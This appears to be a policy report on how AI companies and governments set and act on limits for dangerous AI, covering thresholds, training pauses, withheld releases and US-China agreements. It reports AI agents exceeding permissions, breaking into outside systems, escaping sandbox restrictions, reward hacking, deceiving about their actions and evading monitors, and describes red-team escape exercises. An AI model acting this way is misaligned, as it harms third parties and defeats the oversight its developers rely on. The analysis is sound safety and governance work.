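It is less clear whether the safeguards were good enough. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 per cent for Sol. That left about one request in twelve for OpenAI's separate filters to catch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to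 evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI argued that this mattered less because Astra was better behaved. In tests modelled on an earlier break-in by OpenAI's agents, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, later found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in its simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The tests were different, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but they show how much the decision to release depended on which tests OpenAI trusted.

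### Anthropic's weapons thresholds

As a precaution, AI companies now routinely treat a model as having reached their threshold for biological weapons if they cannot rule it out. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for help with such weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards it had prepared for that level (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025). Anthropic now calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for new ones CB-2.

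Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* shows that it also gave a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same protections as Opus 5. By this point, treating a model as having reached CB-1 changed little, because the company already had filters that check conversations in real time, controls on who can be exempt from them, and security against theft of the model.

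In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, Anthropic said it might analyse less closely whether a model had crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards were already in place. This lets Anthropic protect a model before settling that difficult question, but outsiders may learn less about what the model can do.

Anthropic was less cautious in interpreting CB-2. In April the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert support to make new weapons capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that, "under a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already helped such teams by making them more productive. But it thought the threshold should refer to help closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably change the wording. It did so in version 3.3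 of its policy and, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, called the change a clarification.

In June, under the new wording, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the April wording, that statement would have been close to an admission that the model had crossed the threshold.

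Some evidence supported the narrower reading. Anthropic had asked people with biology doctorates to plan a catastrophic attack with Mythos Preview's help, and every plan had critical flaws, whereas leading experts could consistently produce largely workable ones. Even so, Anthropic was most willing to assume the worst where its safeguards were ready and the assumption had few drawbacks. OpenAI, by contrast, made its precautionary determination about Astra while much of the necessary security work was unfinished.

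### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it to a limited group of partners that maintain important software, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's policy did not require this. The company wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The rest of the document supports this, because Anthropic thought the risk from new biological weapons, which its policy covers, would have stayed low even if it had released the model to everyone.

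The restriction applied mainly to outsiders. Anthropic had given its own staff an early version on 24 February, after checking the model's behaviour for 24 hours. It had never held such a check before wide internal use of a model. By April it was using the model heavily for coding, generating data and other work. Restricting mainly outsiders was reasonable if the main danger was criminal use, but it did nothing about the risk that the model might misuse its access to Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic assessed that risk separately and judged it very low, though higher than for earlier models.

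One written duty did apply. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, its policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the model changes its risk assessment. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed the deadline. If so, Anthropic voluntarily accepted a large commercial restriction but did not meet this much smaller obligation on time.

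In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with filters to block cyber misuse. It limited Mythos 5, which runs without those filters, to selected partners. The public therefore got access to a model of this strength about two months after the original decision, once Anthropic had safeguards it was willing to rely on.

The best-known precedent is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI had no written capability threshold to apply, but it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it published a small version first, then larger ones, and the full model in November. Zvi points out in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI did not know what GPT-2 would make possible, and the model turned out to be harmless, while Anthropic had seen Mythos Preview produce working attacks.

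### The training pauses

In July 2026, during a test of their cyber abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped its strongest models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It restored some of this work fairly quickly, but paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources towards safety.

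OpenAI wrote in its September post that the two-week pause had followed the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. The pause is easily mistaken for a result of the Critical threshold because OpenAI announced it on 18 August alongside its concerns about Astra. The company held back its largest planned run until 28 August, and both the incident and the concerns about Astra seem to have contributed to that delay.

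OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfigured test environment, run by another company, let the models reach the internet even though their instructions said they could not. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the access. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of its tests.

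Anthropic then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, also said that the company had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and had since resumed most of it. Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune that Anthropic was the second of the leading AI companies to disclose such a pause.

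A capability threshold would have been a poor trigger for any of these decisions. Both companies were testing their models because they already knew the models were good at hacking, but they had not expected the models to attack outsiders. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release checks had not warned it of such severe misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the model's developers intended.

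OpenAI stopped much more of its work in September. On the 20th, an agent that was supposed to be offline exploited a configuration error during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half more hours to stop the run. In August, the company had published instructions for staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. If this alert had the highest priority, OpenAI took far longer than those instructions allowed.

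OpenAI then stopped all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

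The pause seems to have made OpenAI's systems safer, though outsiders had little basis for judging whether 11 days was enough. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

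### GPT-6.1 Astra and an unpublished standard

On 28 September OpenAI said it had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests the model sometimes exceeded its permissions and gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions, and it was more deceptive than the previous version. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. OpenAI had made it more persistent with difficult tasks, which is useful to customers but makes a model more dangerous if it persists without permission.

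Jain did not say exactly where the bar was, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short. OpenAI may have had a written internal standard, in which case the limit was written but not public.

The Preparedness Framework may also have influenced the decision. OpenAI had said that for models with Astra's cyber abilities, safeguards must protect against unauthorised actions by the model itself as well as against malicious users. GPT-6.1 Astra was a successor to a Critical model, so it probably had to meet the same requirement. But OpenAI explained the decision in terms of its alignment standards and did not cite the Critical threshold. The timing may have mattered too, because the announcement came the day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington.

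| Decision | Trigger | Did a written rule require it? | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: release in stages (2019) | Fear of misuse | No | Nine months | Full release |
| Mythos Preview: no general release (April 2026) | Strong hacking ability | No | About two months until the general release of Fable 5 | Selected partners used it for defence |
| OpenAI: training pause (summer 2026) | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No published threshold did | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | Training resumed with more monitoring |
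| Anthropic: pause in cyber evaluations and some training (August 2026) | Models entered real systems | No published threshold did | Several weeks for training | Most work had resumed by 31 August |
| Astra: stronger controls and limited cyber access (August 2026) | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level | Yes at Critical, but OpenAI acted before confirming it | 25 days from warning to finding | Release on 3 September with restrictions |
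| Opus 5.5: weapons safeguards (September 2026) | Anthropic treated it as reaching CB-1 | Yes | No announced delay; safeguards continue | Release with filters |
| OpenAI: wider pause (September 2026) | An agent got past internet restrictions | No published threshold did | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra: no October release (September 2026) | Poor results in alignment tests | Unclear | No end date announced | OpenAI shelved the release |

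### Thresholds or discretion

Astra is the best evidence that a written threshold can force a company to act. After making the determination, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of the model's tool use and cited the determination as its reason. The Hugging Face incident is a weaker explanation for this step, because OpenAI had responded to that incident with rules for every model at Sol's level or above. The threshold also gave OpenAI a reason to tell the public about its concerns within a day, before its tests were finished.

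Because of its CB-1 threshold, Anthropic has kept applying its weapons safeguards to new models without having to decide each time whether the danger justifies them. If the safeguards depended on an executive's judgement, the company could more easily drop them when a competitor released a better model.

Mythos Preview weakens the case that thresholds were the main reason companies showed restraint. Anthropic kept the model from the general public without having a cyber threshold, while OpenAI, which had one, began releasing Astra within four weeks of its first warning. The comparison is not entirely fair, because companies had five more months to develop safeguards before Astra came out, and OpenAI still blocked Astra's most dangerous uses. But a company can evidently hold back a model that worries it without having a threshold. A threshold can even make release easier to defend, because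 a company that has met the stated conditions can say it followed its policy.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview extensively for hacking skills even though no threshold depended on the results. Supporters of thresholds could still argue that some companies would look for dangerous abilities less carefully without them. That is plausible for OpenAI, which wrote its framework partly to help it identify such abilities.

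Companies made most decisions to stop training or withhold a model at their own discretion, while thresholds mainly determined which safeguards a model needed. Some of these decisions may not have been fully voluntary, because OpenAI and Anthropic had strong legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem after their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because the company acted on test results before the model had caused any known harm outside it. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is similar evidence, though OpenAI was by then under a lot of outside pressure.

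Because the companies had discretion, they could also decide when to end each pause. The training pauses with known lengths lasted days or weeks, and the companies themselves judged whether they had done enough. OpenAI had much the same freedom with Astra, despite its published threshold.

### Decisions that leave no record

All of this evidence comes from decisions that somebody made public. While explaining its response to the July incidents in its August post, Anthropic revealed that it had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February, after the model learned to earn rewards without properly completing its tasks. In April it had frozen changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Other companies may have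 taken similar steps and never mentioned them, in which case the public record understates how often companies hold back at their own discretion.

A company may also decide not to train a model, or to stop well before a threshold, without telling anyone. If managers release a model despite staff doubts, the company likewise has little reason to announce that it considered waiting. Published thresholds may make this selective disclosure worse for researchers, because a company with a safety framework has a reason to publicise the occasions when it followed the framework.

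Capabilities can go unreported too, either because a company keeps a result to itself or because it never runs the right test. Nobody outside the company can count the models that crossed a threshold without it being reported. Even incidents involving other organisations can stay hidden for a long time. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began a broad review of what its models had been doing, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

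## What governments have agreed about dangerous AI, in writing and without it

### One sentence about nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither leader signed anything, but both governments included the commitment in their published summaries of the meeting, so each can cite the other's statement.

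The commitment limits how armed forces use AI but not what a model can do. It also has the kind of natural break that Schelling looked for, because very few people can order a nuclear strike and the order is a distinct event. Both governments probably gave up little by making the promise, since neither is known to want to give a machine that authority.

A commitment to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons doesn't cover what happens before the order. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), a defence policy magazine, points out that AI can affect that decision through early warning, intelligence analysis or advice. Researchers have found that some language models tend to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. The article also mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026. If a president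 ordered a strike because of such a report, the commitment would still be met, because a human made the decision.

### A channel for incidents nobody has defined

Little further cooperation on AI followed until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During the summit, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol". It would cover best practices for keeping the strongest models away from criminals and other non-state actors, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). China's foreign ministry then announced a less specific plan for an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. China gave no date for the dialogue, and the United States had issued no similar statement when the think tank CSIS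 published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

The summit's main slogan, "strategic stability", had the same problem. Both governments said they wanted it, but Liu (2026) compared their readouts in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* and concluded that the two governments meant different things by it. She called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

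Bessent discussed AI again on 20 September, when he met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of national security incidents involving AI, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. American export controls on chips were not on the agenda for the AI talks. After Xi visited Washington later that week, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

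The two governments may have agreed to have a channel but not on when to use it. A week after the fact sheet came out, Bessent said he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree, as Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*.

For decades, the Soviet Union and the United States relied on a hotline that had no detailed list of triggers, so leaders could use it whenever they wanted to talk. The two countries set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and American leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In October 2016, Barack Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, a use its creators could hardly have foreseen.

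A duty to notify is different, because the government with something to report may prefer to keep quiet. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to tell the other immediately about an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Governments had to use judgement in applying that wording too, but one that hid an accidental explosion would clearly have broken its promise. Under the September announcement, a government that stays silent about an AI incident can say it never thought the incident was serious enough to report.

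Events in 2026 show how much this leaves open to interpretation. Bessent told Brown that the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state actors for cyber or biological attacks. He also said that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. It is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about such an incident, or whether Beijing would have to report a Chinese model that did the same with American data. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company, but a similar attack could easily reach a server in China. Washington would then have to choose between warning a rival and concealing what an American model could do.

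On 10 November Bessent described the dialogue more fully in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not name any capability that either side would treat as too dangerous.

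War on the Rocks therefore classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misreading each other, rather than as arms control. They have no enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's AI development. They could still be useful, because a government that stops taking part gives its rival some warning that relations are getting worse. But such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, the year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information about its armed forces that a European agreement required.

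### What each side can deny about Shenzhen

The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November covers major military operations as well as nuclear weapons, which makes it broader than the one from 2024. It is also less well documented, although The Straits Times reported that Bessent listed it among the main achievements of the trip.

The Chinese readout is much more general than his account. On AI, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports only Xi's call to guard against safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The Czech news site Centrum.cz noted in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

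The readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), also attributes the point about AI to Xi alone, whereas it records that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. This difference may mean little, because readouts are written quickly and Beijing has not contradicted Bessent in these accounts. But if a Chinese commander launched an operation that an AI system had planned and started, Beijing could say that Xi had urged human control of AI in general and had never accepted a rule about military operations.

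The United States would find it harder to deny the understanding, because Bessent, its own Treasury secretary, announced it on television. It could still deny that a particular operation was "major", or argue that a person was involved because an officer had approved the overall plan. Bessent does not run the armed forces, so the Pentagon could also claim that he had summarised the conversation loosely. The White House did not respond to the Epoch Times's questions about the agreement (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

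| Commitment | Where it is recorded | What a government could still deny |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (November 2024) | Both governments' readouts | That using AI for warnings or advice breaks it |
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (September 2026) | White House fact sheet and Chinese readout | That it has to accept any particular limit |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | White House fact sheet and Bessent's remarks | That an incident was serious enough to report |
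| Human involvement in major military operations (November 2026) | Bessent's remarks to CNBC | For China, that it agreed to this rule; for the United States, that an operation was "major" |

If a limit is private and deniable, Xi can accept it without appearing to give way to Washington, and Trump can accept it without a fight in Congress. Kennedy's private assurance about the missiles in Turkey worked partly for this reason. But that assurance involved a single action, and the Soviet Union could see whether the missiles left, whereas an army's use of AI in planning goes on for years and is hard to observe.

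Both armed forces also have reasons to test the limit. On 30 September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities, according to Frudd. China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA. Requiring an officer to approve each step slows the system down, so both forces will be tempted to reduce that approval to a formality.

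The understanding may also depend too much on two men. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump had about two years left in office. The unwritten understanding between Nixon and Meir outlasted both of them, but later American and Israeli leaders had their own reasons to keep it and could see that neither side had broken it. The public version of the rule Trump's successor would inherit consists of two slightly different sentences from a television interview.

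The United States could strengthen its side of the agreement without China's help. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress had passed neither by late November. A statute would give American officers a definition to follow, and Chinese officials could read it, though it would not bind China.

### The White House Accord

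On 29 September 2026, four days after the fact sheet on China, Trump and six technology executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump described it as morally binding.

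The accord contains no capability thresholds. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its own procedures, but would have no common standard for deciding that a model was too dangerous to train or release. The lack of a common standard matters because the companies' own policies cover different dangers. OpenAI's list of thresholds includes hacking, for example, but Anthropic's does not. An agreement between the companies could have closed such gaps, but this one left each company's limits unchanged.

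There is a reasonable case for starting this way. Six competitors probably could not have agreed on numbers quickly, and thresholds have needed frequent rewriting. Auditors might also give outsiders a way to verify what companies do, which mattered most to the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues. A later agreement could add thresholds once the auditors were in place, but the accord does not commit anyone to doing so.

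The government also has an unwritten limit. Bessent told Brown that government reviews of new models were voluntary, but that the administration reserved the right to intervene if a company went ahead despite safety concerns. He did not say whose concerns would count or how serious they had to be. When Brown's colleague asked him about executives who feared losing control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down."

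The one benefit of this vagueness is that the government could act on a danger nobody had listed, and most of the training pauses in 2026 followed incidents of that kind. Whether the vagueness makes companies more careful depends on how severely they expect the government to intervene. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A company that heard this might reasonably expect a mild penalty, and companies are most likely to take risks when the limit is vague and the penalty is mild.

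### The campaign for written red lines

Scientists had proposed more specific limits two years earlier. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They published a consensus statement with five red lines.

| Red line in the Beijing statement | What the wording leaves open |
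|---|---|
| No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | How much assistance is enough |
| No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly | What counts as "unduly" |
| No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | What the increase is measured against |
| No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How large the losses must be |
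| No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other lines | How anyone would discover this |

Four of the lines concern what a system can do or help people do, and the one on power concerns how it behaves. The difference became important in 2026, when OpenAI judged that Astra could attack well-defended systems without human intervention, so the model arguably crossed the line on cyberattacks. OpenAI released it with safeguards, which would satisfy a company framework but not the Beijing wording, because a system with safeguards can still do what the statement forbids.

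The researchers knew their lines were not ready to enforce. They asked for methods to make the lines testable before any system came near them, and wanted developers to be responsible for showing that their models would not cross them. They also proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. The statement bound no government, but it showed that Chinese and Western scientists could agree on a list of dangers.

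The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders. More than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to put them into effect with robust enforcement. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley organised the call.

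The obvious objection to the call was that it did not name a precise red line. People who disagree about where a limit should be can all sign a request for limits, so the long list of signatories is weak evidence of support for any particular one. The call may even have hidden disagreements that would emerge as soon as anyone drafted a treaty. Many of the signatories might have refused to sign the Beijing list, for example.

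The organisers answered that governments should choose the lines. They published examples, such as bans on letting AI control nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves, but only as illustrations. Their reply has merit because diplomats rarely adopt a text that campaigners have written for them, and a detailed list would have given each government an item to reject. It is also normal in international negotiations to agree that some limits are needed before agreeing on their wording.

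But it is a poor fit for the deadline. Governments that began without a draft had only fifteen months to choose the lines, define them, agree on enforcement and start applying it themselves. Russell and others had already conceded in their World Economic Forum article that even the ban on advising on weapons of mass destruction was hard to define.

As the end of 2026 approached, the two countries with the most advanced AI had published nothing that met the call's demands. The Shenzhen understanding is the closest they have come to a red line, but it has no text and no enforcement. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. China's foreign ministry had dismissed proposals by American executives to slow AI development as "fear-mongering". Trump and Xi expected to meet once more before the deadline,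 at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

States might also limit each other's AI without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an arrangement in which, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

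The argument is that a state that is behind in AI has a strong reason to stop a rival from building a far more capable system. The rival may be able to use that system to disarm or coerce everyone else, or it may lose control of it, in which case everyone may suffer. The weaker state could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack the power supply or cooling of a data centre, and finally bomb the building. A leading state that expects this response has less reason to race.

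Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. The arrangement requires no signed agreement, because each side only has to understand what the other could do. They recommend ways to make it safer, such as clarifying the order of escalation and building data centres far from cities. They also want states to threaten only destabilising projects and leave ordinary commercial AI alone.

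A destabilising project is hard to define. "A bid for dominance" describes an intention, and officials' words are not much help in identifying such a bid. Trump said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent has said that the United States must stay ahead and, according to The Business Times, that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins. Taken literally, these are announcements of a bid for dominance, but China has presumably heard them as ordinary political talk.

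A capability would make a firmer trigger for sabotage, and Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI that improves AI without human help. But this capability develops gradually, and even METR, using Anthropic's private data, could not say for certain whether the company had reached its threshold for automated research. If reaching that threshold were the trigger, China could have claimed that sabotage was justified when Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026.

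Even if a rival's AI capability were visible, a state's decision whether to sabotage it would still depend on the likely losses and the chances of success. Suppose, for illustration, that a state would lose 100 units if its rival won dominance, that sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of preventing this, and that the state would lose 20 units to retaliation. If p is the chance that the rival's project would otherwise succeed, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 100 × p, or 50p. This exceeds the loss from retaliation when p is above 40 per cent. If sabotage has only a 25 per cent chance of working, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent but the state fears losing 200 units to its rival's dominance, the threshold is 20 per cent.

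The trigger therefore depends on what the worried state believes about the project, how good it thinks its saboteurs are and how much it fears losing. The leading state cannot be certain of any of these. It could stop at what it considers a safe distance and still be attacked because it underestimated its rival's fear.

### Whether a rival could see enough

Jason Ross Arnold raised a related objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state can watch a rival buy chips and build power lines, but these are a poor guide to what the rival's models can do, because satellites can't detect a better training method. The state could miss a dangerous project or sabotage a harmless one. The second mistake is especially risky because the victim would know it had done nothing to deserve the attack.

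Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the idea later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Besides using satellites, intelligence agencies can recruit a company's employees or read its messages, and AI companies are not well protected against determined governments. Deterrence also works without perfect information, because a leading state that thinks it has a fair chance of being caught may decide that a secret bid is not worth the risk. The title also implies that critics need to offer something better.

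The reply about spying is persuasive for plans, because a company can hardly devote most of its computing power to one project without hundreds of people knowing. It is less persuasive for capabilities, which the companies themselves have often discovered late. A Chinese agent who had read every document that METR saw would still not have known whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold.

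In the repeated game, a modest chance of detection was enough to keep both sides from secretly crossing the threshold, unless doing so brought a very large reward. Hendrycks and his co-authors assume that the reward is close to world dominance. If they are right, a leader might accept a high risk of sabotage, particularly if an attack would only delay the project for a few months.

Sabotage could also make the next decision harder, because the attacker would probably know less about its rival's AI work afterwards than before. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, inspectors no longer knew where its enriched uranium was. A state whose data centres had been attacked would have good reason to hide its next project, spread it across many sites and stop talking to its rivals about AI. A copy of the model's weights might also survive elsewhere. The comparison with Iran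 is imperfect, since a large training run needs far more electricity than a store of uranium and is harder to hide.

### Showing restraint instead

A state that fears sabotage can also try to convince its rival that it isn't making a bid for dominance. In the calculation above, this lowers p. If the rival's estimate falls from 50 to 30 per cent, the rival no longer has a reason to attack, even though neither side's technology has changed.

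Fuhrmann's findings on nuclear latency give this idea some support, since states that could build a bomb but held back had better relations with their rivals than states racing for one. Japan can keep a large plutonium stock partly because inspectors can see how the material is used. But Iran was bombed in 2025 even though American intelligence agencies did not think it was building a weapon.

A state's restraint is convincing only if a state that was racing would find it hard to imitate. A government planning to race could still give a speech about human control. Holding back a product costs a company money, but it reveals little about how the company uses the model internally. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos Preview from the public while its own staff used it heavily. A government could demonstrate restraint most convincingly by letting a rival see how its companies divide their computing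 power, or by letting foreign experts watch tests of the most capable models. Governments are reluctant to do this because it would also expose commercial and military secrets.

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected from the US–China dialogue would be a small step in this direction. If each side explained how it tests for dangerous abilities, the other could better judge whether a claim of restraint was plausible, though it would not learn the results for any particular model. Neither government has shown much interest in more visible restraint. Bessent described American policy to Brown as "safe acceleration", and the United States tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Chinese officials could easily see the tighter chip restrictions as an attempt to win the race.

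Wang, who wrote the sabotage proposal with two others, has since become more worried about the race itself. In an essay of 22 November 2026, quoted by VOA, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than people. He asked researchers to leave the "default path". Deterrence by sabotage was meant to stop one state from overtaking the others, and it would do much less to prevent a danger that several states were approaching at the same speed.

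## Whether anyone can tell that a threshold has been crossed

A company that promises to stop at a threshold has to find out when its model reaches it, and a rival government has to find out with much less access to the model. Both depend on capability evaluations, which involve more judgement than a single score suggests. Testers choose a set of tasks, try to get the model's best performance on them, score the results, and then infer what the model would let people do in the real world. They can make mistakes at any of these steps, and may overestimate or underestimate the danger as a result.

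| Step | Mistake that makes a model look less dangerous | Mistake that makes it look more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a test | The test leaves out the ability that matters | The test covers only tasks that are easy to mark |
| Getting the best performance | The model lacks tools that an attacker would give it | The model gets help that an attacker would not have |
| Scoring | A bug marks correct answers as wrong | The model finds the answers instead of solving the task |
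| Inferring real-world risk | Users get better with practice | The test leaves out the difficult practical work |

### From a dangerous ability to a score

Testers can rarely measure a dangerous ability directly, because they don't want to ask a model to help make a real pathogen, for example. They use safer substitutes, and prefer tasks that a computer can mark. That preference is a problem for thresholds on automated AI research, because much of the work is deciding what to study, which is hard to mark automatically. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In METR's post on these results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving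 rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that the capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that tests of this kind badly overstate what AI can do at work. OpenAI's data on its own research tasks showed much slower growth between June and October than METR's trend would predict. He used little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures, so his argument may not apply to every company.

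The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance. A model that fails without tools often succeeds with better software and instructions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies, therefore treats a claim about a model's ability as a claim only about the test set-up if the testers don't report how they elicited that ability. Models may also behave differently when being tested.

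A genuine success in a test shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails might still succeed in a different set-up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore concludes that it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task. Companies make precautionary determinations because of this difficulty.

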